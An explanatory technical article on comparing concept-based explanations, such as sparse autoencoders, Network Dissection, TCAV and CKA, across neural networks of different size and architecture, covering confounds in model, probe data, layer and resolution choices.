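# Comparing concept-based explanations across neural networks of different size and architecture

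## What a concept-based explanation is and why models are compared with it

A concept-based explanation describes what a neural network computes in terms of properties that its inputs share, such as "striped", "wheel" or "legal language". An older method, the saliency map, marks the parts of an input that contributed most to a decision. For a picture of a zebra, it may highlight the animal's flank without showing whether the stripes, the colour or the outline mattered. A concept-based explanation is meant to name the property that mattered. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same contrast.

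Researchers built most of these methods to explain one network at a time, but they can also apply them to two networks to investigate which concepts both have and which only one has. This is hardest when the networks differ in size or in architecture, the arrangement of their parts, because a given unit in a small network then has no natural counterpart in a large one. It may also be unclear whether two explanations differ because the networks do or because the method treated them differently.

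### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network transforms its input in stages called layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces one number for a given input. These numbers form a vector called the layer's activations. The way this vector varies across inputs is the layer's representation, and later layers can distinguish two inputs only to the extent that their vectors differ.

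It would be convenient if each unit stood for one concept. Mostly it does not: single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, as Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, point out. So current methods look for a concept in a direction instead, meaning a list of weights, one for each unit. To score an input on the concept, one multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products. Suppose that a layer has three units and that the direction for "striped" is (2/3, 2/3, −1/3). Four images might then give these values:

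| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score for "striped" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Striped shirt | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Plain horse | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Green field | 0 | 5 | 7 | 1 |

For the zebra, the weighted sum is 8/3 + 10/3 − 3/3 = 5. No cut-off on a single unit separates the striped images from the rest, because unit 1 has the same value for the zebra and the plain horse, unit 2 for the zebra and the field, and unit 3 for the shirt and the horse. A cut-off of 3 on the weighted sum classifies all four images correctly.

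The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that networks represent concepts as directions. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) identify it as the basis of the sparse autoencoders described below. Such methods may miss a concept that a network stores in some other way.

### Named concepts and extracted concepts

One family of methods starts with named concepts. An analyst chooses a concept vocabulary, gathers examples of each concept and tests the network against them. Network Dissection does this by matching single units to labelled image regions, and TCAV does it by measuring how sensitive an output is to a concept defined by example images. The results are easy to read, but they cover only the concepts the analyst chose.

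The other family extracts concepts from the activations and leaves the naming until afterwards. The analyst runs a probe dataset of n inputs through the network and stacks the activations of one layer into a matrix A, with a row for each input and a column for each of the d units. An algorithm then looks for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to A:

A ≈ UW

This is the notation used in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025). W is the dictionary. Each of its k rows is a direction in activation space that the analyst reads as one concept. U holds the concept coefficients, the amount of each concept in each input. Here the directions combine to form the activations, whereas in the zebra example the activations were measured against a direction.

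Take three images, three units and k = 2, with the dictionary rows (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3):

| Image | Activations (row of A) | Coefficients (row of U) | Coefficients under a rival dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped shirt | (2, 4, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Green field | (0, 1, 3) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Zebra on grass | (2, 5, 3) | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |

The last row is 2 × (1, 2, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 3) = (2, 5, 3). An analyst who looks at which images have high coefficients would probably call the first entry "striped" and the second "grass". Real activations never fit this exactly. For example, if the zebra's activations were (2, 5, 4), the same coefficients would leave a reconstruction error of 1 on the third unit.

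The rival dictionary in the final column has the rows (1, 1, −3) and (0, 1, 3). It also rebuilds all three images perfectly, but with it the shirt contains two parts of "grass". Both dictionaries have the same reconstruction error, so choosing between them requires a further constraint. Rocchi and colleagues show that the main extraction methods differ only in this constraint. ACE allows each input a single concept, ICE requires the directions to be at right angles, and CRAFT allows no negative numbers in either matrix, which would rule out the rival here. Sparse autoencoders limit the number of non-zero coefficients, which would also count against the rival because it needs five and the first dictionary needs four.

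### Sparse autoencoders and superposition

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) arrives at the factorisation by training a small network of its own. The first half, the encoder, computes coefficients u from activations a; the second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations from the dictionary:

u = ReLU((a − b)E + c)

â = uW + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the matrices E and W and the offsets b and c. In the basic version, training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ‖u‖₁ over many inputs. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, a constant λ times the sum of the coefficients, pushes most coefficients to exactly zero. A larger λ gives fewer active concepts per input and a worse reconstruction. Another common version, also described in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest coefficients.

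An SAE dictionary usually has more entries than the layer has units, because a layer can represent more concepts than it has units if only a few occur at a time. A dataset may involve thousands of concepts, but any one image or sentence involves only a handful, so a network can give concepts directions that overlap slightly. This is called superposition.

For example, two units can represent three concepts in superposition if the concepts' directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first concept is present, the activations are (1, 0). They score 1 on the first direction and −0.5 on each of the others, and ReLU turns the negative scores into zeros, so the reading is correct. If the first two concepts are present together, each scores only 0.5. If all three are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Superposition therefore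 works as long as few concepts occur together, a condition that the sparsity constraint builds in.

The analyst chooses how many entries the dictionary has, so that number is not a count of the concepts the network represents. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, for example, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 3,072 and 6,144 entries on the same 768-unit layer.

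### Decodable, displayed, used

Saying that a network "has" a concept can mean any of three things. The concept may be decodable, which means that a linear probe (a linear classifier or regression trained on the activations) can recover it on new inputs. It may be displayed, which means that the explanation method gives it its own entry. Or the network may use it, so that changing the part of the activations that encodes it changes the output.

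"Grass" in the small matrix above shows how the three can differ. It is decodable, since unit 3 exceeds zero exactly when there is grass in the picture. Whether it is displayed depends on k. With k = 2 it gets an entry, but with k = 1 the algorithm has to cover everything with a single blended direction, and grass drops out of the explanation although the layer is the same. Now suppose the next layer computes a zebra score of 3 × unit 2 − unit 3. The zebra on grass scores 15 − 3 = 12, and so does the shirt, which makes this a poor zebra detector. Removing the grass entry from the zebra on grass changes the activations to (2, 4, 0), which also score 12, so the network does not use grass at all.

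The same thing happens in trained models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, when the model is instructed to give wrong answers. They ranked the 16,384 entries of an SAE twice, by alignment with the probe and by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responds to each entry. The top 100 entries on each list had 12 in common. Removing entries that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing entries that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random entries flipped 1 per cent. This order is unsurprising because one of the lists already measures sensitivity, and on held-out statements the gap narrowed to about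 12 against 8.5 per cent. The small overlap is more informative, because it shows that most of the entries best aligned with the probe are not the ones to which the answer is most sensitive.

A weak probe result also does not prove that a model does not use a concept. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) give a counterexample from a single vision transformer (a network that handles an image as a grid of patches) trained to count shapes in synthetic pictures. In the last layers, a probe could read the total from a patch containing a shape more than 90 per cent of the time, yet swapping in that patch's activations from another image left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but the same swap changed the answer.

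A concept missing from a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) dictionary may still be readable from the layer's activations. An SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information than the activations it is computed from. Peng and colleagues use this limit to explain why, in an earlier evaluation on 113 text classification tasks, classifiers trained on SAE coefficients did not outperform classifiers trained on the raw activations.

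A comparison can mislead when two models agree on one of these counts and differ on another. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether four language models represent which broader category a thing belongs to. The relation was linearly decodable in all four, but in Qwen3 14B the corresponding directions only weakly affected the words the model predicted.

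### What a similarity score leaves out

A simpler way to compare two networks is to compute a single number. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) for this purpose. CKA runs the same inputs through both networks, calculates how similar each pair of inputs is within each network, and measures how well the two sets of similarities agree. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and does not change when the activations are rotated or uniformly rescaled. CKA does not require matching units between the networks, so the layers may differ in width.

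CKA scores depend partly on the size of the networks. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated representations score above zero, and that the excess grows with the width of the layers relative to the number of inputs. For two unrelated layers of d uncorrelated units with equal variance and n inputs, the expected score is roughly d/(n + d), so 500 images and 500 units give about 0.5 even when there is no similarity. Reporting the best match over all pairs of layers also raises the scores of deeper networks. The paper corrects for these effects by shuffling the inputs of one network many times and counting only the similarity that exceeds what shuffling produces. After this correction, most of the reported tendency of larger models to converge in CKA disappeared. That finding is still disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han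 and colleagues, 2026) replies that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend, and that among language models the trend keeps its direction when the layers are held fixed.

Even a well-corrected similarity score measures only how much two representations agree overall. A CKA of 0.7 between two bird classifiers could result from one of them lacking any concept of a blue jay's tail, or from small differences across all concepts. Kondapaneni and colleagues designed their method to distinguish such cases. It extracts concepts from one network and tests whether the other network's activations can predict each concept's coefficients. In their example, two models share the concept "sky background", but one represents "bluejay tail" poorly.

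### Where the comparison is useful

Someone choosing between a large model and a smaller, cheaper one usually compares their accuracy, but two equally accurate models can have different internal representations, and one may then transfer better to new data. *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* (2020) was an early attempt to look beyond accuracy. It studied distillation, the training of a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". Teachers generally encoded more visual concepts on the object itself than their students did, and students encoded more than comparable networks trained without a teacher, though in one case the student encoded more than its teacher. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compared GPT-2 with its distilled copy and found that computations short enough for the student's fewer layers survived, while longer ones collapsed rather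 than degrading gradually.

A compressed copy raises a similar worry, since it is supposed to be the same model. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B to 7 bits and used one fixed SAE to read the activations of both the original and the copy. The copy predicted text slightly better by the usual measure, with perplexity 5.6 per cent lower than the original's. Yet 18.7 per cent of the active SAE entries no longer closely tracked their original behaviour (a correlation of 0.9 or less). These entries had degraded but not disappeared, and the test does not show that the model used them.

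Counting shared concepts can also mislead. Elluru and colleagues compared two compressed copies of BLIP-VQA, a model that answers questions about images. A pruned copy, with half its weights removed, shared 98 per cent of its concepts with the original, against 64 per cent for a copy with its weights rounded to 4 bits. But the pruned copy's shared concepts pointed in very different directions from the originals (an average cosine similarity of 0.10, against 0.69 for the rounded copy), and the pruned copy lost more accuracy. The concept figures come from only 672 images, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

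Tests written in advance can catch only the behaviours people thought to test for, so they can miss unexpected behaviours in a new model. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) argues for comparing models through a jointly learned dictionary for this reason. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found a concept, present only in Qwen, that tracks alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made Qwen willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, so the network actually uses the concept the method found. The concept appeared in all five repetitions of the procedure. However, a single comparison can also flag thousands of other candidates, and perhaps only a small fraction of them correspond to meaningful risks.

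## Choosing the models, the test data and the layers

Before extracting any concepts, an analyst has to choose the two networks, a probe dataset and at least one layer in each network. These choices can hide a real difference between the explanations or create one unrelated to size or architecture.

### Models that differ in one respect

The cleanest way to test whether larger networks rely on more concepts is to compare several sizes from one family, all trained on the same data with the same objective (the quantity that training optimises, such as agreement with human labels). Comparing a ResNet-50 with the largest model in *DINOv3* (2025), by contrast, changes the size, architecture, objective and training data all at once. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, in which each activation depends on a small neighbourhood of the layer below. It has about 25 million parameters and usually learns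 from the labels of ImageNet, a collection of some 1.3 million photographs. The DINOv3 model is a vision transformer with 7 billion parameters that learned without labels from a far larger collection. If the transformer has an extra concept, any of the four differences could be the cause, and an analyst cannot tell which by examining the concept more closely.

The training objective may be an especially important confounder. Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, calculated CKA for pairs of 64 vision models on 23 image datasets and checked whether pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on the others. Relative similarity was most consistent among self-supervised models, which learn without labels, and less consistent among models trained on labels or captions. Architecture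 and size did not appear to be major factors. These results are about the stability of similarity scores, not concepts directly. The study also cannot completely separate the effects of the models' attributes, because those attributes are correlated.

Concept counts can also differ between networks with the same architecture. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, extracted concepts for individual ImageNet classes at four layers of each network. A ResNet-50 trained on labels had an average of 10.4 concepts per class in the first of these layers and 3.0 in the last. CLIP's ResNet-50, which learned to match images with captions, had 11.1 and 2.4. These gaps are small, but a difference of that size between two architectures would be weak evidence of an effect of architecture if their training also differed. CLIP's ResNet-50 was also trained on different images,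 so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective.

Taking all the models from one family does not always solve the problem. The smaller DINOv3 models are distilled from the 7-billion-parameter one, so a concept that they share with it may be inherited. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) recommends comparing models that were trained independently for this reason. (Its method also needs both models to split text into the same tokens.)

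Training different architectures on the same data can still put one at a disadvantage. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that large vision transformers trained on 300 million images learned to attend to nearby patches as well as distant ones in their lowest layers. The same transformers trained only on ImageNet did not learn to attend to nearby patches, and they performed much worse. Convolutional networks have local processing built in. So when both architectures are trained only on ImageNet, a difference between them may partly reflect the transformer having too little data.

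Matching the networks for accuracy makes it unlikely that one has more concepts merely because it is better at the task, but it leaves other differences uncontrolled. Two classifiers that are each right on 80 per cent of images can disagree on as many as 40 per cent of them, if their errors never coincide. Ciernik and colleagues point out that models that behave alike can have different intermediate representations, so even identical outputs would not guarantee similar representations. Matching may also introduce a confound, because a small network that is as accurate as a large one has often had extra help in training, such as more data or a teacher network.

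### What the probe data contains

An explanation that uses named concepts can include only those labelled in the probe dataset, and how often a concept occurs there affects whether it looks important. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of the probe dataset by explaining the same network, a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, with each of two datasets. These were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103, both labelled with objects and their parts.

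They tried three methods, and the explanations changed under all of them:

- A regression predicted the network's output from the labelled concepts. For "hockey arena" it selected grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.
- Network Dissection gave very different labels to 60 of 123 units. One unit was a "pool table" detector according to ADE20k and a "horse" detector according to Pascal.
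- For TCAV, they fitted a direction to each of 32 concepts in each dataset. The two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, which is close to unrelated.

The TCAV result is weaker evidence than it seems, because both sets of directions recognised their concepts well, and many different directions can separate the same images in a layer with hundreds of units. The changed labels are stronger evidence. A unit could get different labels because it responds to both pool tables and horses, but its score for the other dataset's concept usually fell below the threshold for counting as a detector. The researchers suspect that the labels changed because the concepts are not equally common in the two datasets. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 per cent of Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k images.

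Comparing two networks requires at least using the same probe images for both. Ramaswamy and colleagues also advise choosing images that resemble the training data, but no single dataset can do this for two networks trained on different data. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the comparison on a second probe dataset, closer to the other network's training data, and check whether the networks still differ in the same way.

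Probe data can also hide a difference between models. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared the base version of Gemma-2-9B with the version tuned to follow instructions. The two had similar activations at corresponding layers throughout the network on ordinary web text, but their later layers were much less alike on prompts that contained instructions.

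### Concepts that are harder to learn than the classes

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network detects the fixtures first and infers the room from them, which is doubtful if the fixtures are harder to detect than the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether concepts are harder to detect than classes by training linear probes for the concepts on the activations of a ResNet-18. They scored concepts and classes by normalised average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the right images above the others, adjusted for how common the right images are. The median was 7.6 per cent for the concepts in Broden, the collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, and 37.5 per cent for the scene classes. For a dataset of bird species, the medians were 2.3 per cent for the concepts and 65.9 per cent for the species.

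They also looked at the five most important concepts in the explanation of each of ten scene classes. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3, all five were harder, with scores from 39.9 for "toilet" down to 9.6 for "screen door".

The comparison between classes and concepts is somewhat uneven, because a whole network had learned the classes while each concept got only a linear classifier on existing activations. Still, a concept that a probe can barely detect is a poor basis for comparing networks. If it just passes the detection threshold in the large network and just misses it in the small one, the explanation shows the concept as missing from the small network, although the scores differ only slightly. Dropping such concepts helps, provided that the analyst drops them for both networks. Filtering each network's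 concepts separately would leave two lists of different lengths, and the counts would no longer be comparable.

### How many concepts people can use

The same paper tested how many concepts a person can handle. Each of the 125 participants, recruited online, saw ten images and guessed which of four classes the network had predicted. Some first ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present, and the explanation computed a score for each class from their answers. Others saw only example images of each class.

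| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

When participants could choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and were shown the accuracy of each, 82 per cent preferred 8, 16 or 32, and 6 per cent preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues derive an upper limit of 32 from this. The limit reflects participants' patience and preference more than their understanding, since they made predictions about as accurately with 32 concepts as with 8. It applies to explanations shown to people. If an analyst cuts both networks' explanations to 32 concepts before counting, the networks will appear to use the same number of concepts regardless of what they represent.

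The choice of which concepts to keep is unstable. In *UFO*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) kept the network and the probe images fixed and varied only the goal of the explanation. It had to reproduce either all the output scores or just the predicted class, using concepts that were either binary (present or absent) or graded. Any two versions typically shared only one or two of their ten most important concepts for a class. Part of this difference may come from the candidate lists, which also varied somewhat between versions. Comparing two networks still requires the same explanation goal as well as the same images.

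### Which layer to compare with which

One option is to match layers by relative depth. If one network has 12 layers and the other 48, layer 3 goes with layer 12 and layer 6 with layer 24. This assumes that both networks go through the same stages and that the deeper one spreads each stage over four times as many layers.

In language models, layers at the same relative depth roughly correspond. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the 14B version, and the maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth. Wolfram and Schein passed 2,048 texts through 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and, for each text, found the ten others with the most similar activations. In every pair of models, these sets of neighbours overlapped most between layers at similar relative depth. But the correspondence can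 be uneven. Between Mistral-7B, with 32 layers, and Llama-3.1-70B, with 80, the early layers matched almost one to one, while the middle layers of the larger model corresponded to fewer layers in the smaller one. If a 12-layer and a 48-layer network aligned like that, layer 3 of the smaller network would match layer 3 or 4 of the larger one rather than layer 12, which is at the same relative depth.

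Relative depth is a worse guide when the architectures differ. Raghu and colleagues used CKA to compare every layer of a ResNet with every layer of a vision transformer. The lower half of the ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer, the upper half resembled the next third, and the transformer's highest layers resembled nothing in the ResNet. Pairing the two networks' midpoints would therefore compare different stages of processing. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026) also found, for ResNets and vision transformers, that relative depth gives some information about which layers are similar but does not adequately explain the similarity scores. A less strict approach is to search a window of layers around the expected depth. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) formally defines such windows, based on the observation that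 networks of different depth often have matching directions at nearby but not identical depths.

Another option is to measure the similarity of every pair of layers and take the best score. This drops the assumption about order, but it assumes that each layer has a single counterpart and that the similarity score identifies it. It also requires 576 comparisons for our two networks, against 144 for two networks of 12 layers, and the extra comparisons inflate the best score further. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected excess for unrelated networks grows at most in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of pairs, so the upper bound is about 13 per cent higher for 576 pairs than for 144.

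Their shuffling correction therefore has to cover the whole search. Each shuffle applies the same order to all layers of one network, and one records the maximum over all pairs. The value that only 5 per cent of these maxima exceed becomes the new zero point τ:

corrected score = (observed maximum − τ) / (1 − τ)

With τ = 0.50, an observed maximum of 0.60 becomes 0.20, and any maximum below τ counts as zero. Correcting each pair separately before taking the maximum does not remove the inflation. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) has since applied the correction for the maximum to all its similarity measures. Shi and colleagues object that such a correction can erase a real trend, so it is sensible to report results for fixed layers too.

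Even with such corrections, choosing the two layers that agree most tends to select the pair with the fewest exclusive concepts, which makes it a poor way to find differences. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) argues against matching each layer to a single counterpart, since one layer may correspond to a mixture of several. Its method spreads each layer's match over many layers while requiring that every layer be fully matched. This suits a comparison between a 12-layer and a 48-layer network of the same kind, but it would suit the transformer above less well because the transformer's top layers have no real counterpart in the ResNet.

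The simplest option is to use the last layer before the output, here layers 12 and 48. This assumes that both networks have reached the same stage of processing there, which is fairly close to true for two classifiers trained on the same labels. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) cites earlier findings that supervised networks of different architectures have closely aligned final representations on ImageNet. It also cites findings that supervised networks concentrate class information in their deeper layers, whereas self-supervised networks distribute various attributes across all their layers. Comparing the last layers of a supervised and a self-supervised network may therefore measure where each holds its information rather than how much it has.

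The last layer can also hide differences. In the networks that Kowal and colleagues examined layer by layer, the number of concepts per class peaked at around 20, about 30 to 40 per cent of the way through the network, and fell to about two at the end, typically the object and its background. Almost any two ImageNet classifiers will look equally simple at the last layer. When comparing networks with different architectures, it is safer to extract concepts at several depths and report all of them.

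### Layer width and input resolution

Matched layers may still differ in width. A linear probe has one weight for each unit, and it can normally fit even random yes-or-no labels if there are fewer than about twice as many images as units. With 1,000 images, a probe can therefore normally fit random labels on a 768-unit layer but not on a 384-unit layer. Testing on new images shows whether a probe has merely fitted its training labels, and training on several times as many images as the wider layer has units makes this unlikely. Width also raises the CKA similarity that layers show by chance. Gröger and colleagues show that, for a score based on shared nearest neighbours, chance agreement depends only on the numbers of neighbours and inputs. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, it is about 1 per cent at any width.

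Resolution determines how small a concept can be and still be detected. The final convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 divides an image into a 7 × 7 grid. To label the grid, the *UFO* paper gave each of the 49 cells the most common object in it, so a lamp that never fills most of a cell would be missing from the labels. A vision transformer may have a far finer grid. When transformers have different patch sizes, they can be given the same number of patches or the same number of pixels, but not both. *DINOv3* compares transformers with patches of 14 and 16 pixels by giving them images of 448 × 448 and 512 × 512 pixels respectively, so that both have 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. The second group therefore receives about 31 per cent more pixels. If all the images were 224 × 224 pixels, the grids would have 256 and 196 patches.

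### Segments that are fixed in advance

Some extraction methods cut images into segments and look for concepts among them. The way they cut can decide the result. ACE, the older method, segments each image by colour, feeds the segments to the network one at a time and groups those with similar activations. The Visual Concept Connectome segments each image by the network's own activations instead. It starts from the highest selected layer and subdivides the segments at each lower one. Kowal and colleagues measured how much of the image an average concept segment covers under each method:

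| Network | ACE, range over four layers | Connectome, lowest to highest layer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 1.9–2.4% | 4.2, 11.9, 23.9, 47.9% |
| VGG16 (convolutional) | 2.2–2.8% | 3.5, 6.8, 15.5, 46.8% |
| MViT (transformer) | 1.0–2.5% | 7.5, 15.2, 28.1, 50.1% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 1.3–2.4% | 10.0, 24.4, 35.8, 54.1% |

With ACE, concept sizes vary by less than 2 percentage points across all architectures and layers, but with the Connectome they differ by up to about 20 points between architectures and over 40 between layers. ACE could not have found these differences because it segments each image by colour before the network computes anything. Every network receives the same segments, so the network affects only how they are grouped. The near-equal sizes are therefore no evidence that the networks' concepts are similar in size.

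The Connectome's figures also need some caution. Each layer's segments subdivide those of the layer above, so segments have to get smaller towards the input, and part of the difference between layers comes from the procedure. The procedure doesn't force ViT-B to have larger segments than VGG16, so the gap between architectures is better evidence. But that gap depends on which four layers the researchers picked in each network, and they give no rule for picking them.

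The following choices should be fixed before extraction and reported with the results:

| Choice | Keep the same | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Family, training data, objective | Any distillation between them; accuracy and how far their errors overlap |
| Probe data | Images and labels | How often each concept occurs; results on a second dataset |
| Concepts | Vocabulary and explanation goal | How well a probe reads each concept in each network |
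| Layers | Matching rule | All depths examined; number of pairs searched; shuffled baseline |
| Width | Number of inputs | Units per layer; scores on new inputs |
| Resolution | Either grid or pixels | Both |
| Segments | Method and settings | Whether they come from the image or the activations; average size |

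## Scoring each model against a fixed list of concepts

After choosing the models, images and layers, an analyst can compare two networks most directly by testing both against the same list of concepts. Two methods from 2017 still shape how people do this. Network Dissection gives evidence about which concepts appear in a layer's activations, and TCAV about which ones the network uses to make predictions.

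### How Network Dissection counts concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced the method for convolutional networks in *Network Dissection*. The method needs images labelled with the location of each concept, so they built a dataset called Broden by merging five labelled datasets and adding colour names automatically. Broden has 1,197 concepts in six categories: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to whole images.

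The procedure for a layer is as follows:

1. Run all the Broden images through the network and record each unit's activation at every position in every image.
2. For each unit, find the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all these positions.
3. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image and mark the pixels that reach the threshold. These pixels form the unit's mask M.
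4. Compare the mask with the region L that people labelled with a concept, adding up over all images that have labels of that category: IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|. IoU stands for "intersection over union".
5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.
6. Count the different concepts that the layer's units have received. This is the number of unique detectors.

Suppose that the images contain a million pixels in total, so that a unit's mask covers 5,000 of them:

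| Concept | Pixels labelled | Shared with the mask | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 8,000 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 0.083 |
| Car | 60,000 | 3,500 | 61,500 | 0.057 |
| Road | 150,000 | 500 | 154,500 | 0.003 |

For "wheel", the union is 8,000 + 5,000 − 1,000 = 12,000, so the intersection over union is 1,000 / 12,000 = 0.083. The unit becomes a wheel detector, even though 70 per cent of its mask lies on cars and 20 per cent on wheels. If four of a layer's five units receive the labels "wheel", "wheel", "dog" and "grass", and the fifth receives none, the layer has four detectors but only three unique detectors.

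The 0.5 per cent rule also excludes large concepts. In the example, even if the whole mask lay on roads, the IoU for "road" would be only 5,000 / 150,000 = 0.033. A concept that covers more than an eighth of all the pixels can never pass the 0.04 cut-off if its category is labelled throughout the dataset. A concept about as large as the mask needs an overlap of only 8 per cent to pass. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the order of the networks.

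"Network Dissection" describes the IoU as "comparable across networks". The percentile threshold partly supports this, because doubling all of a unit's activations leaves its mask unchanged. But the threshold does not correct for a coarser activation grid, which makes small concepts harder to outline.

Bau and colleagues also had online raters check the method's labels for a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, that was trained to recognise places. Among the units that people could describe, the raters accepted 71 per cent of the method's labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37 per cent of the method's labels and 82 per cent of those written by people. The method's figure is low there because Broden has too few colours and textures to describe most of that layer's units.

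### The architecture ranking of 2017

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the paper, compared five architectures at their last convolutional layer. ResNet-152 had the largest number of unique detectors, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues concluded that deeper architectures seem more interpretable.

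When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG came first. The last convolutional layer has 2,048 units in ResNet-152, 512 in VGG-16 and 256 in AlexNet, so a ResNet has many more chances to match a concept. If a ResNet had 300 unique detectors and a VGG 150, the ResNet would have twice as many concepts but half as many per unit. Zhou and colleagues prefer the plain count because it better reflects how many different concepts a layer covers. That is reasonable, but the ranking then reflects width as well as depth. They found that widening AlexNet alone raised its count.

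Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, complicates the ranking further. Adding it to AlexNet considerably lowered the number of unique detectors, while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the representation, so that a concept no longer lines up with a single unit. ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 use batch normalisation, while the original VGG-16 and AlexNet do not. ResNet still ranked first, but the size of its lead is a poor measure of how many concepts its representation contains.

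An AlexNet trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training, had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Three AlexNets that differed only in their random starting weights had similar detector counts, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the larger differences.

The number of unique detectors also depended on the training task. Networks trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, had more than networks trained on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the many objects that make up a scene. Broden may also give these networks an advantage, since all its scene labels and many of its object labels come from the scene photographs of ADE20k.

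Twelve self-supervised networks, nearly all based on AlexNet, had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. They learned from tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles, predicting the order of video frames or colouring grey photographs. The network trained on grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, as one would expect if units come to represent what the task requires.

### Concept counts for newer models

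These results are dated. All five architectures are convolutional, and self-supervised training has changed so much since 2017 that the finding about texture detectors should not be applied to a model such as DINOv3.

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, counted concepts in four vision transformers that shared an architecture (12 layers of 768 units) but were trained differently. They used CLIP-Dissect, in which CLIP scores how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each probe image. The method then gives each unit the word that best fits the images that activate it most. It needs no labelled regions. Early layers had fewer than 100 different concepts and late layers about twice as many. The transformer trained on labels tended to have the most, and MAE, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of images, had the fewest.

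Unlike the order of the 2017 networks, that order depends on how one discards weak labels. Dorszewski and colleagues kept the units whose label fitted better than the average for their layer, which left roughly 310 to 330 units per layer in every transformer. This makes the labelled units easier to compare but hides any difference in how many units have a clear label. They note that with one fixed threshold, DINOv2, a self-supervised model, would stand out for having more concepts.

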